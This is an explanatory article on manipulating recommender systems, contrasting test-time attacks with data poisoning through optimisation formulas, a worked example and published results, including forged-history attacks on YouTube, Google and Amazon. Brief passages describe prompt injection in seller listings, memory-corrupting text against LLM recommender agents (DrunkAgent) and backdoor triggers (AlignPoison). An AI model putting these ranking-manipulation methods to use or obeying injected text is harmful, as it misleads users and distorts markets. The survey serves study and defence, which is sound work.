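# Test-time attacks on recommender systems and how they differ from data poisoning

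## How a recommender builds a ranking and what outsiders can change

A recommender system ranks items, such as products, videos or news articles, for each user and shows that user the top of the list. Shops, streaming services and social networks rely on recommenders because their catalogues are too large for anyone to browse. A high place on the list brings clicks and sales, so sellers and publishers have a motive to push their own items up or a rival's down.

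Outsiders can manipulate a recommender's rankings in two broad ways. Data poisoning adds false records, typically ratings from fake accounts, to the recommender's training data, which changes the system that training produces. A test-time attack leaves the trained system unchanged and alters something it reads when it builds a ranking, such as a product photo, a user's viewing history or a web page. The recommender's design determines how much an outsider can do with either method.

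### Training and serving

A recommender is trained on a record of users' past interactions with items. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu et al., 2021) describes the usual set-up as a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds the user's rating of that item, or a mark for a click. Nearly all the cells are empty because each user has interacted with only a small part of the catalogue, and the recommender's task is to predict the missing values.

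Matrix factorisation, the most widely used of the traditional methods, gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. To predict a score, the system multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A user with the vector (0.9, 0.1) and a film with the vector (0.8, 0.3) get 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Training adjusts these numbers, which are the model's parameters, until the predicted scores are close to the recorded ones. Neural recommenders replace the simple multiplication with a network and have more parameters, but these are also learned from the records.

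Serving begins when a user opens the page. In the simplest case, the system takes the user's predicted scores, drops the items the user has already rated and shows the K highest of the rest (the "top-K list"). Large services have too many items to score them all with their best model, so they work in stages. Google's online class on recommendation systems lists three. Candidate generation quickly narrows the catalogue; on YouTube, it reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A slower, more precise model then scores these candidates and picks about ten to display. Re-ranking applies further rules, such as removing items the user has explicitly disliked or moving fresher ones up. In pipelines built around a language model, engineers usually call the stages the retriever, the reranker and the generator, which is the model that writes out the recommendation.

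The social network X gives an unusually open view of a deployed pipeline. It published the code of its For You feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The documentation from X (2026) sets out what happens at each request:

- The system fetches the user's recent engagement history (likes, replies, shares) and the list of accounts that the user follows.
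- It collects candidate posts from those accounts, and from everyone else through a similarity search.
- Filters remove duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and muted keywords.
- A neural network estimates the probability of each action that the user might take on each post.
- The final score is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight. Likes and reposts carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones.

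The first step matters most for test-time attacks. The recommender rereads the user's history at every request, so a like from this morning can change this afternoon's feed without any retraining.

### Four kinds of model and what they read

Designs differ in what the trained model reads at serving time, and each input is a place where an outsider might interfere.

| Model type | What it reads about the item | What it reads about the user | What an outsider might alter |
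| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier-only collaborative filtering | An identification number | An identification number | No item content |
| Image or text model | Photo, title or description | An identification number or past items | The listing |
| Sequential recommender | Numbers or content of past items and candidates | The ordered list of recent items | The history |
| LLM-based recommender | Item text, sometimes web pages | History or profile, often as text | The listing, the history, the pages, any stored memory |

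Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?* that an identifier-only model keeps one row of learned numbers per item and looks it up by the item's identification number. The model doesn't use the title, photo or description, so a seller who rewrites a listing doesn't change the item's current scores. A new photo may attract some shoppers, and their clicks may enter a later round of training. This kind of model also can't handle new users and items, because collaborative filtering can infer nothing about them until the operator updates the model (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Recommender System*). Fake accounts opened after training therefore have no effect until that update, at which point the attack is poisoning.

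Models that read images or text replace the stored row with the output of an encoder, a neural network that turns a picture or a sentence into a vector. If someone swaps the photo, the encoder returns a different vector and the score changes, even though the model's parameters stay the same. Yuan and colleagues tested such models on headlines from Microsoft's news service and cover images from the clothing retailer H&M and the video site Bilibili. Content-only models reached accuracy comparable to that of identifier-only ones, but only when the researchers trained the encoder together with the recommender, which sometimes took more than 100 times the computation. Large operators commonly avoid this extra computation by running a ready-made encoder over the catalogue and feeding the resulting vectors to the recommender. An edited photo then takes effect when the operator next encodes it, which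 may not be immediately but requires no retraining.

Many systems combine identifiers with content. *ID Embedding as Subtle Features of Content and Structure for Multimodal Recommendation* (2023) describes VBPR, a matrix-factorisation model that adds a score from the item's image to the score from its identifier. A doctored image changes only the image score. "Semantic IDs" usually depend on content too. According to *When Text-as-Vision Meets Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (2026), most methods for making them pass an item's text and image through pretrained encoders and derive a short code from the resulting vectors. An edit to the listing can change the code if the operator recomputes it.

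Sequential recommenders, such as the widely used SASRec, predict the next item from the ordered list of items a user has interacted with. These lists can be short. Yuan and colleagues kept the latest 23 items per user for news and the latest 13 for clothing and videos, partly to save memory. With 13 entries, one false click makes up a thirteenth of the model's input about that user. These models long represented items by identification numbers (IDs) alone, and *Understanding ID-Text Complementarity in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) traces the more recent move to text and images. A seller may therefore be unable to influence an ID-only recommender by changing a product description, but anyone who can write into a user's history may influence it easily.

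LLM-based recommenders use a large language model to score, rank or select items. In the common form, described in *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the user's preferences and past behaviour go into a prompt with the candidate items, as text or as semantic IDs, and the model generates the recommendation. In a second form, the language model only supplies better item descriptions or user profiles to a conventional recommender. Some newer systems are agents that keep a memory of the user and call search tools before they answer. Wang and colleagues list ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus as industrial uses of language models in recommendation.

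When candidates share one prompt, they can affect each other. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour items near the start of the candidate list, whereas order typically makes no difference in traditional recommenders. X's engineers added a mask so that each post's score depends on the user and not on the other posts in the batch. Without such a mask, a sentence in one seller's description could in principle change how the model treats a rival's product.

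### Who can reach the inputs

Sellers have the easiest access. Marketplaces let them write their own titles and descriptions and upload their own photos, so they can attack without creating fake accounts or breaking into anything. A seller may simply change the text to praise the product, but may also add a prompt injection, which is text written for a language model to follow as an instruction. Sellers can edit only their own listings.

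A user's history is harder to get at, but a third party can sometimes reach it through the user's own browser. In cross-site request forgery, a web page that the user visits makes the browser send a request to, say, a video site where the user is logged in, and the site records the visit as the user's own. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, call the result profile pollution and credit Xing and colleagues with showing that YouTube, Amazon and Google search were open to it. Fang and colleagues also note that an attacker who depends on forged requests will struggle to reach many users. Huang and colleagues add that the attack does not work on item-to-item recommenders ("people who viewed this also viewed"), because there is no user profile to pollute.

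When a recommender searches the web before it answers, the model reads text from people who may have no account with the service and no product in its catalogue. Writing pages to suit such systems is called generative engine optimisation, and *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) treats it as a way to control rankings. If an agent has a memory, outsiders can attack that too. Wang and colleagues describe an attack called DrunkAgent, which uses inconspicuous text to corrupt what the agent stores about the user. The bias towards the attacker's item then persists across sessions, as it would after poisoning, even if the model's parameters have not changed.

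### What attackers want and what they know

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, divide attacks by goal into targeted attacks, which promote or demote particular items, and untargeted attacks, which degrade the recommendations as a whole so that users lose patience with the service. Most work concerns promotion, and the usual measure is the exposure rate, the share of users whose top-K list contains the target item (many papers call it "hit ratio"). Fang and colleagues treat demotion as a special case of promotion, since an attacker can lower an item's rank by raising others above it. A seller who can edit only their own listings usually has no other way to demote a competitor's item.

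A large multiple of the exposure rate can be misleading because an unpopular item starts with almost no exposure. Fang and colleagues report that adding fake users equal in number to 1% of the normal users made the system recommend an unpopular item to about 580 times as many people. When they compared their method with an earlier attack, an unpopular item's exposure rate was 0.4% with theirs and 0.0% with the earlier one.

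An attack can target one user, a group or everyone. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) compared the three using altered product images. The attack was weakest against the general population, where one image has to be a compromise among many tastes. It worked better against a segment, for which the attacker knew a single item in each user's history, and best against specific users whose histories the attacker knew in detail.

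Attackers are conventionally divided into three types by how much they know about the system. Zhao and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the training data and the model's architecture and parameters, and who can therefore compute gradients, which measure how much the score would change for a small change in each part of the input. Few real outsiders have all this information, and Zhao and colleagues value the setting mainly as a worst case. A grey-box attacker has part of the information. A black-box attacker has access to neither the model nor its training data, and typically sends queries and adjusts the attack based on the outputs.

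Papers define grey-box and black-box attacks differently. For Fang and colleagues, grey-box means that the attacker knows the algorithm but not its parameters, and black-box means only that the attacker does not know the algorithm. A "black-box" attacker in one paper may therefore have data that another paper's definition rules out, so it is worth checking what the attacker had.

The middle grade is probably the most realistic for a determined outsider. Zhao and colleagues give the example of Amazon, where anyone can collect the public ratings and reviews, train a surrogate model on them and run a white-box attack on the surrogate. The attacker hopes the attack will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the real system. Operators sometimes make this easier. If a shop uses a public encoder, an attacker can download the same one. X releases a small pretrained version of its ranking model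 with its code, and outsiders can use it to run retrieval and ranking end to end. However, an attack that succeeds on this two-layer model may well fail on the production model.

### Where the labels come from

Recommender researchers took the division of attacks by time from adversarial machine learning, the study of how deliberately altered data can mislead a model. Fang and colleagues drew the analogy in 2018, writing that poisoning attacks manipulate a recommender at "training time" and profile pollution attacks do so at "testing time". The term "testing time" comes from the practice of trying out a finished model on a held-back test set, but it doesn't mean that the attack takes place in a laboratory. Huang and colleagues repeated the pairing in 2021. A year later, Zhao and colleagues widened it by contrasting poisoning with "evasion" at the inference or test stage, when the model is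 already trained and fixed.

Researchers still make the distinction, but they apply it unevenly. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey now covers papers up to 2025, separate robustness in training from robustness in inference and use the term "test-time perturbations", which includes accidental noise as well as attacks. They then cover only the training phase because, they argue, collaborative filtering is poorly suited to the study of robustness in inference. That reason is sound for models that use only identifiers but much weaker for other models.

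Wang and colleagues (2026) mostly sort attacks by what the attacker alters: item text, interaction data, or an agent's memory. This grouping may not match the division between training-time and test-time attacks. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants a trigger phrase during training and benefits later, when the phrase appears in an item's description. Zhang and colleagues' survey, which covers only training-time attacks, lists tampering with item information alongside fake users. Classifying an attack that edits a product description therefore requires knowing whether the model learned from the edited text before it produced the ranking.

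## How test-time attacks and data poisoning differ formally

A test-time attacker and a poisoner usually both want to raise a target item's exposure rate, but they differ in what they can change. Writing each attack as an optimisation problem makes this difference exact. It leads to most of the practical differences, such as speed, cost and how to undo the damage.

### The two problems

Let E stand for the target's exposure rate. It depends on the model's parameters, θ, and on everything the model reads when it builds the rankings, x, which includes the target's photo and text and the users' histories. The operator gets the parameters by training on a record D of past interactions. Training searches for the values that minimise a loss L, a number that grows as the model's predictions move away from the record:

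> θ* = the θ that minimises L(D; θ)

In a test-time attack this step is over and θ* is a constant. The attacker swaps x for an altered input x′ and solves

> maximise E(x′; θ*) over x′, with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Depending on the input, "distance" may be the change in pixels, the number of words replaced or the number of history entries added. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020), in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, write the altered input as x + δ, where δ is a deliberate change, not random noise.

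A poisoner leaves x alone and adds a set P of false records to D:

> maximise E(x; θ*(P)) over P, with at most m fake users in P
>
> where θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P; θ)

In data poisoning, the model's parameters depend on the attacker's choice of false data, because the operator trains the model on it. Training is itself an optimisation problem nested inside the attacker's, so the whole problem is called bi-level. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for poisoning in general. It describes the attacker as alternating between an inner step, which trains a model on the real and false data together, and an outer step, which revises the false data. The model in the inner step may be a surrogate for the operator's.

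The exposure rate E changes in jumps, because an item is either in a user's top K or outside it. This is a problem for both attackers, since gradient methods need a slope to follow. Fang and colleagues (2018) therefore replaced E with a smooth loss. For each item in a user's list, the loss is close to one while that item is well ahead of the target and close to zero once the target has passed it.

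Poisoning is also harder because the attacker needs to know how the whole trained model would shift if one fake rating changed, whereas a white-box test-time attacker can directly compute how the target's score responds to each pixel. The obvious way to measure that shift is to retrain the model for every candidate set of fake users. Huang and colleagues rule this out for deep networks, which take too long to train, and instead build a surrogate that imitates the poisoned system.

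Another way round is an influence function, which estimates the effect of refitting without doing it. At θ* the loss is at the bottom of a bowl. Taking one record away tilts the bowl slightly, and the lowest point slides a short way. The distance depends on how strongly that record was pulling on the parameters and on how steep the sides are. For n records, removing record z changes a predicted score r by approximately

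> (1/n) · ∇r(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

Reading the formula from right to left, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the added record. Multiplying it by the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, gives the shift in the model's parameters, and multiplying that shift by ∇r gives the change in the score. The estimate is good for small changes and gets worse as the attacker adds more records.

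Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, used this formula to find the 400 real users whose ratings most affected the target's predicted scores, and designed the fake ratings for only those users. As a second shortcut, they computed the gradient by assuming that a fake rating changes the items' vectors but not the real users' vectors. The shortcuts did little to weaken the attack. On ratings from the review site Yelp, adding fake users equal to 0.5% of the number of real users raised a target's exposure rate in top-10 lists from 0.15% to 22.6%, compared with 16.5% when the attack was aimed at 400 randomly chosen users.

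### A worked example

Suppose a recommender shows each user one item (K = 1) and, as in matrix factorisation, scores each item by the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector. It has two established items, A = (0.9, 0.2) and B = (0.3, 0.8), and a target item, T = (0.5, 0.5).

| User | A | B | T | T with 0.25 added to each feature | T with 0.35 added to each feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
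| (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.19 |
| (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

T comes second or ties for second with everyone, so its exposure rate is zero.

Suppose first that an encoder derives T's two numbers from its photo, and that the seller can edit the photo to raise each number by up to ε. No user has a negative taste for either feature, so the best attack raises both by the full amount. With ε = 0.25, T passes B for the second user, and the exposure rate becomes one third. The other two users still see A and B. With ε = 0.35, T also passes B for the third user, by 0.85 to 0.80, and the exposure rate becomes two thirds. The first user sees T only if the rise exceeds 0.40. The attack changes neither the encoder nor the users' vectors.

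Now suppose that the recommender learns T's vector from behaviour, as the mean profile of the users who clicked it. This rule is a crude stand-in for training that can be worked by hand. Four real users, whose profiles average (0.5, 0.5), have clicked T. The attacker opens four accounts with the profile (1, 1) and clicks T from each. The clicks have no effect until the operator next refits the model, when each of T's features becomes (4 × 0.5 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 0.75. The smaller photo edit produced the same vector and won the same user, so someone who saw only the rankings could not tell which attack had occurred.

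The same rule gives the number of fake accounts needed for each user. One account lifts T to (0.6, 0.6), which is enough for the second user. The third user takes seven accounts and the first takes seventeen, because each new fake click moves the average less. The number also depends on how popular T already is. If 400 real users had clicked T, the attacker would need 400 fake accounts to reach (0.75, 0.75), but the photo edit needed would be the same as before.

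### What follows in practice

The most visible difference is delay. Unlike an edited listing, fake clicks take effect only after the operator retrains the model, and outsiders generally don't know when that will happen.

The attacks also differ in how they can be undone. If the seller restores the original photo, T returns to (0.5, 0.5) at the next reading. Deleting the four fake accounts leaves T's learned vector in place until the operator refits the model without their clicks. Even then, the old ranking may not return. Suppose four real users with the profile (0.6, 0.8) clicked on T while it was ranked first. The mean of the eight real clickers is (0.55, 0.65), which scores 0.85 with the second user, still above B's 0.82. An edited photo could attract the same genuine clicks, so a test-time attack can also have a lasting effect once the model learns from them.

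The number of users a test-time attack affects depends on which input the attacker controls. Altering one person's history changes only that person's recommendations, while altering a listing can affect everyone for whom the model scores the item. Data poisoning can also affect all users, including people the attacker knows nothing about, because fake training records change parameters that all users share. A fake user can also rate any item in the catalogue, whereas a seller can edit only their own listings.

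Because parameters are shared, poisoning can also change the scores of items other than the target. The photo edit in the example leaves the scores of A and B unchanged, though it might not if a language model read all the candidates in one prompt. Fake users, however, normally rate some other items, called filler items, to resemble real customers. Suppose A also had four real clickers, averaging (0.9, 0.2), and the four fake users clicked A as filler. A would become (0.95, 0.6) and score 1.05 with the second user, the same as T, so the attacker would have promoted a competitor.

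Test-time attacks and data poisoning require different resources. A seller who edits a photo needs computing time, and perhaps a surrogate model or some queries to the real one. A poisoner needs accounts, and the number grows with the size of the platform. Mao, Wang and colleagues point out in *IndirectAD* (2025) that 1% of a service with a million users is 10,000 accounts. Operators can trace accounts that share an internet address, so attackers spread them over many hijacked computers. Fang and colleagues cite a finding that half of such machines maintained fewer than ten fake accounts each.

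Fake-user detection works only against poisoning. In 2018 Fang and colleagues trained a detector on features of each user's ratings, such as how far they stray from an item's average. With fake users at 1% of the number of real ones on Amazon video ratings, it missed 22% of the fake users and wrongly flagged 7.3% of the real ones. Among 5,073 real users, that is about 370 people flagged to catch some 40 fakes. Removing the flagged accounts cut the exposure rate of a randomly chosen target from 6.3% to 2.0%, compared with 0.1% without an attack. The detector would have had no effect on a test-time attack that edits an item's photo or text, because its input is the ratings, which the edit doesn't change. The operator would have to inspect the photo or text itself, and sellers have many honest reasons to change those.

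### Two poisoning results for scale

Fang and colleagues attacked a graph-based recommender, a type they say eBay and Huawei's app store use. The recommender treats users and items as points joined by ratings and takes a random walk from each user, jumping back to the start with a fixed probability. It ranks items by how much time the walk spends at them. The attack adds fake users one at a time. For each fake user, it solves a simplified version of the poisoning problem to choose ten filler items, draws their ratings from the range that real users gave, and gives the target item the maximum rating.

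The 580-fold rise mentioned earlier comes from the Amazon ratings, where about 51 fake users (1%) raised the exposure rate of unpopular items in top-10 lists from 0.01% to 5.8%, or roughly 290 of the 5,073 real users. On film ratings from MovieLens, the same share of fake users raised the rate to only 0.4%. Fang and colleagues suspect that sparse data is easier to attack, and the worked example suggests one reason, which is that a few fake ratings weigh more when an item has few real ones. The Amazon items had between four and five ratings each on average, while the films had about 59.

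The headline figures overstate how much the optimisation matters. Fake users with randomly chosen filler items reached 3.2% on the same Amazon test. Fang and colleagues also used fake users designed for the graph-based system to attack matrix factorisation. These raised a randomly chosen Amazon target from 0.01% to 41.6%, but fake users with random filler items raised it almost as much, to 41.4%.

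IndirectAD, from November 2025, needs far fewer accounts. It picks a "trigger" item that the intended audience is easily persuaded to like and ties the target item to it, instead of pushing an unappealing target directly. The attacker trains a surrogate model on part of the platform's data, tries each candidate trigger for one round of optimisation and keeps the one that performs best. The fake users then interact with both the trigger and the target, so the recommender learns to treat them as related. Further rounds of optimisation refine the fake profiles.

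Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD on Amazon book data with ten fake users, which they count as 0.1%. Among a group of users with similar tastes, the target's exposure rate in top-20 lists rose from zero to 1.14%, while an earlier attack with the same budget stayed at zero. With five fake users, IndirectAD reached 0.38%. When the audience was a random third of all users, these rates fell to 0.40% and 0.01%. The attack also transferred from the surrogate to two neural recommenders. The effects are small in absolute terms. The published percentages for the similar-taste group move in steps of 0.0952, or one in 1,050, so the 1.14% appears to rest on about twelve appearances in users' lists.

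Neither result comes from a live service. Mao and colleagues warn that an attacker on a real platform would also face the cost of registering accounts, checks on the timing of clicks, and bot and fraud detection. They also note that their attacker has data from the same platform or a closely related one. An established detector did badly against IndirectAD, but a simple one based on unusual pairings of items did better. At the larger budget, it scored a fake user as more suspicious than a real one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

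### Does the effect appear with the parameters fixed?

An attack works at test time if the altered input changes the target's exposure with the model's parameters frozen as they were before the attacker acted. If the exposure changes only after the model is refit, the attack is poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes much the same distinction when it classifies attackers by capability. Poisoners control some of the training data, while evasion attackers control the data that the deployed model receives.

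An edited listing that the operator later uses for training can have both effects. A laboratory can separate them by training two models and serving each with both versions of the listing:

| | Original listing at serving | Edited listing at serving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on the original | No attack | Test-time effect |
| Model trained on the edit | Poisoning effect | Both together |

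An experiment that retrains on the edited listing and then serves it measures only the combined effect (the bottom right cell), so its result shouldn't count as evidence for either attack alone. The same applies to profile pollution experiments that retrain the model.

Continuously updated models make it hard to classify attacks by date, because a model that learns from each hour's clicks trains and serves at the same time. The test still works if "fixed" refers to a copy of the parameters saved just before the attack. The operator can run this comparison, but an outsider usually can't. Timing is weak evidence, because frequent updates can make poisoning look immediate and a cached list can delay the visible effect of a test-time attack. When an attacker has polluted some users' histories, other users' recommendations are better evidence. If those change too, something shared across users,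 such as the model's parameters, has probably changed.

It is unclear whether the counts in a co-visitation table are parameters. The table records how often the same people visit two items, and a site uses it to fill a panel such as "people who viewed this also viewed". Yang, Gong and Cai attacked such systems in 2017 by injecting fake joint visits. Fang and colleagues note that the attacker sometimes doesn't need an account, because some sites count visits from anyone. If 40 visitors to item A also viewed B and five also viewed T, another 36 fake joint visits to A and T put T ahead of B. No neural network is retrained, and the change is immediate if the site updates its counts live.

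It is still poisoning if the terms are to remain useful. This recommender learned the counts from its users, so they must be held fixed in a test-time attack. The same applies to the graph in the recommender that Fang and colleagues attacked. That recommender's only numerical setting is the probability of jumping back to the start, which the attack never alters, so a literal reading of "parameters" would classify a textbook case of poisoning as a test-time attack. The workable rule is to hold fixed everything the system has computed by pooling users' records, whether stored as network weights, counts or a graph.

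Adding a page to a retrieval index is a test-time attack, because the page can change the recommendation only as an input. The index stores an entry computed from the page's own text, and the parameters of the retriever, reranker and generator stay the same. Some search indexes also store statistics pooled across the collection, such as how rare each word is, but one page hardly changes them. Many people call this "poisoning" the index, understandably, since the page may stay there for months and affect every user whose question retrieves it. But the operator can remedy it by deleting the page, without retraining. The attack becomes poisoning in the strict sense only if the operator later trains a model on the page.

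Backdoor attacks, which rely on planted triggers, fit neither class. NIST describes them as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. In a recommender, a backdoor can work without control of the testing data. *AlignPoison* (2026) attacks generative recommenders with false histories designed to promote an item to users whose own histories contain a certain trigger. The default triggers are popular items, which real users supply themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to alter anything at serving time. The attacker queries the live recommender to design the false histories, but only reads its output. The attack has no effect if the model's parameters are frozen, so it is poisoning.

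### How researchers measure success

Exposure rates from different papers are comparable only when the list length and the group of users match. In one test by Fang and colleagues, the same attack had an exposure rate of 6.7% when each user saw one item and 23.1% when each saw twenty. Budgets given as percentages are also hard to compare, because the number of fake accounts depends on the number of users. In IndirectAD, a budget of 0.1% fake users meant ten accounts on the book data and three on MovieLens, and on a service with a million users it would mean a thousand.

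Some studies instead report the predicted purchase probability, the model's estimate of how likely a user is to buy the item, usually averaged over users. This measure responds to small changes that the exposure rate misses, but it can rise without changing what any user sees. In the worked example, adding 0.05 to each of T's features raises its score with the second user from 0.70 to 0.77, but the user still sees B. Researchers who have a model's scores but no full catalogue to rank against may have to rely on this measure, although it is weaker evidence of a successful attack.

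Rank change is the number of places the target item moves. Averaging it over all users can be misleading, because users won't see a move from 9,000th to 4,000th place, while a move from 11th to 10th may put the item on the screen. In one IndirectAD experiment, the target reached the top 20 for about 0.36% of the intended users, but its average position was around 20,300th out of 20,679 because it was near the bottom for nearly everyone else.

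Overall accuracy shows whether the recommender still works for its users. The usual measure is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit the nearer the top the recommender places items the user wants. In a common test, one such item is hidden from the model and earns a credit of 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. An item ranked below the cut-off gets zero, and the final figure is the average over users. An attacker promoting one item wants overall NDCG to stay the same, since a drop might alert the operator.

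NDCG results can be misread in two ways. Mao and colleagues compute NDCG for the target item, so a high value means that the attack succeeded, not that the recommendations are accurate. Also, some large drops in accuracy come from experiments that no outsider could carry out. Deldjoo and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which adversarial changes to a model's parameters cut NDCG by 21.2%, compared with 1.6% for random changes. That experiment is a stress test of the model rather than a test-time attack or data poisoning, because it altered neither the inputs nor the training data.

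Perceptibility is how easily a person or a detector could notice the alteration. Researchers often infer it from the perturbation budget, assuming that a small change in pixels or words is hard to see. This inference can be wrong, since replacing a single word can make a title absurd, and a slight change of brightness may go unnoticed even though it alters every pixel. Perceptibility also matters less for some attackers than the computer-vision literature suggests. A seller is entitled to upload an entirely new photo, and needs only to keep it attractive to buyers and within the marketplace's rules. For poisoning, perceptibility depends on whether the fake profiles stand out from real ones.

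The number of queries is how many times a black-box attacker must consult the real system before the attack works. An attack designed wholly on a surrogate may need none. For other attacks, the count matters because operators can limit or monitor requests and because each query may be slow. To find out how a marketplace ranks an altered photo, a seller may have to publish it, wait for the system to encode it and look up the item's new position, so a method that needs thousands of queries in the laboratory could take months on a real listing. In a system with several stages, researchers may also count how often the altered item passes each stage.

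## Tests on live services

Outside researchers testing a live service can't freeze the model's parameters or read its scores. They can only change some of its inputs and see what it displays. In the best-known early tests, from 2013 and 2014, researchers forged entries in users' histories. Since 2024, most targets have been assistants built on language models, and the altered input has been a web page.

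### Forged histories on YouTube

In 2013, Xing, Meng and colleagues, in *Take This Personally*, promoted videos, web pages and products of their choice on YouTube, Google search and Amazon by writing into users' histories. Their attack has three steps:

1. Work out how the service turns a history into recommendations, from published papers or by experiment.
2. Choose "seeds", which are the videos, searches or product views that will lead the service to recommend the target.
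3. Insert the seeds into the victim's history through cross-site request forgery, from a web page that the victim visits.

The attack needs no password and no flaw in the browser, though the victim usually has to be signed in to the service.

At the time, the list beside a playing YouTube video held 20 to 40 suggestions, two of which depended on the viewer's history. YouTube chose those two using co-visitation data, its record of which videos the same people watch. To find seeds, Xing and colleagues watched other videos from the target's channel on a new account and noted which ones led YouTube to recommend the target. Some seeds also led YouTube to recommend unwanted videos. YouTube didn't recommend anything a user had already watched, so the researchers added the unwanted videos to the victim's history too. They made it look as if the victim had started these videos but not enjoyed them,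 so that the videos wouldn't trigger recommendations of their own.

The researchers sampled 100 channels from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and picked 25 target videos from each. For each channel, they polluted a new account and used it to view 114 videos. Every time, targets filled both personalised places and appeared among the first 12 suggestions. A new account is the easiest case because it has no earlier history to weaken the effect of the seeds.

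They then tried the attack on 22 volunteers with long watch histories, promoting 15 videos from a channel that averaged about 2,000 views per video. Each volunteer watched three videos they chose themselves and reported the suggestions. For 14 of the 22 (64%), at least one promoted video appeared all three times. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 80%. Xing and colleagues give no rate for the same volunteers before the attack, but a channel with so few views probably would not have appeared in that many lists by chance.

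Ten volunteers let the researchers study their accounts further. Accounts with longer histories tended to resist the attack better, with clear exceptions. One account with almost 3,500 past viewings showed a target nearly 80% of the time, perhaps because YouTube seemed to favour longer videos and the targets were longer than the videos it would otherwise have suggested. The volunteers watched their videos straight after the attack, so the test doesn't show how long the effect lasts, though their histories suggested that YouTube was still using videos watched two weeks earlier.

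### Where the YouTube attack becomes poisoning

In the tests on existing channels, other users had already created the links between seeds and targets by watching both. The attack changed only the victim's history, so it was a test-time attack. The forged views may also have entered YouTube's shared counts, but a few views would hardly have changed the figures for a popular channel.

A new video has no such links. To promote one, Xing and colleagues uploaded two three-minute videos, a seed and a target, and asked volunteers to watch them in sequence. 65 views of the seed and 68 of the target were enough to link the two. An attacker could pay crowd workers to do the same or use a network of hijacked computers. This step is data poisoning, even though the viewers are real people, because it changes data that YouTube has pooled from its users.

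The researchers then inserted the seed into the history of fresh accounts, which is again a test-time step. The target appeared in all 114 viewings and ranked first in 80. It never appeared for fresh accounts with unaltered histories, so the poisoned link alone wasn't enough to reach a user who hadn't watched the seed. The researchers don't describe a trial with a polluted history but no arranged joint viewings, so the result measures only the combined effect of the two attacks.

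### Google search and Amazon

The method also applied to Google search, which ranks web pages rather than products. Google adjusted results to a user's last few searches and, separately, to their long-term history. Someone who searched for "inexpensive furniture" and then for "maternity clothes" tended to see cheap maternity clothes. The short-term attack inserted one to three search terms distinctive of the target page. The long-term attack inserted 25 terms, about as many as an attacker could fit into 30 seconds before Google treated the searches as automated. The long-term attack counted as a success only if the page was still promoted after 20 unrelated searches.

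| | Short-term attack | Lasting attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages in second to tenth place that moved up | 371 of 846 (44%) | 851 of 4,959 (17%) |
| Pages from later screens that reached the first | 358 of 1,290 (28%) | 80 of 11,020 (under 1%) |
| Successful attacks that also worked on ten volunteers' accounts (average) | 97.1% | 77.8% |

The short-term attack raised most of the pages it promoted by only one or two places, and it moved a page from second place to first in just 1.1% of attempts. The effect wore off after ten minutes or four searches, whichever came first. The lasting attack did not always work, but its effect persisted longer when it did. Of 100 pages it had promoted, 72 were still promoted after 60 further searches.

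The researchers chose the samples in ways that favour the attack. For the short-term test, they used only pages that listed a keyword no rival result shared, which left 2,136 of about 90,000 candidates. For the lasting attack, they tried 25 sets of search terms per page and kept the best. A real attacker could do the same on a spare account, but would need to prepare each target separately. On the volunteers' accounts, the researchers tested only attacks that had already worked on empty accounts.

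Amazon kept a visitor's recent product views and latest search in the browser's cookies, so the attack also worked on people who hadn't signed in. Four lists on the home page depended on the views, and a fifth depended on the search. An attacker could promote a particular juicer by forging a search for its model number or a view of a product that people often bought with it.

Xing and colleagues tried this on the 100 best-selling products in each of Amazon's 32 categories and succeeded about 78% of the time. The rate was 5% for gift cards, where Amazon's own cards kept appearing instead. It was 25% for films and television, partly because Amazon recommended a different episode or the whole series.

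They also tried 3,000 products chosen at random. Forged views worked at least half the time for products in the top 2,000 of their category, and forged searches worked at least 30% of the time for those in the top 10,000. The attack worked less often for lower-ranked products, probably because few people buy an obscure product together with anything else. Sellers of these products had the most to gain from the attack. All the Amazon tests used fresh accounts. This matters less than it did on YouTube because Amazon considered only the latest activity, but for the same reason, a victim's own next search would replace a forged one.

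### Targeted advertising

*Your Online Interests* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) examines how a website could make money from the same technique. Websites sell advertising space through an ad exchange, which chooses ads partly by what the visitor has been browsing. Advertisers pay more to reach some kinds of visitor. A dishonest website can therefore load, say, health pages invisibly in its visitors' browsers, so that the exchange sends those visitors expensive health ads. Like a recommender, an exchange uses the visitor's history to choose what to show, but its choice also depends on the advertisers' bids.

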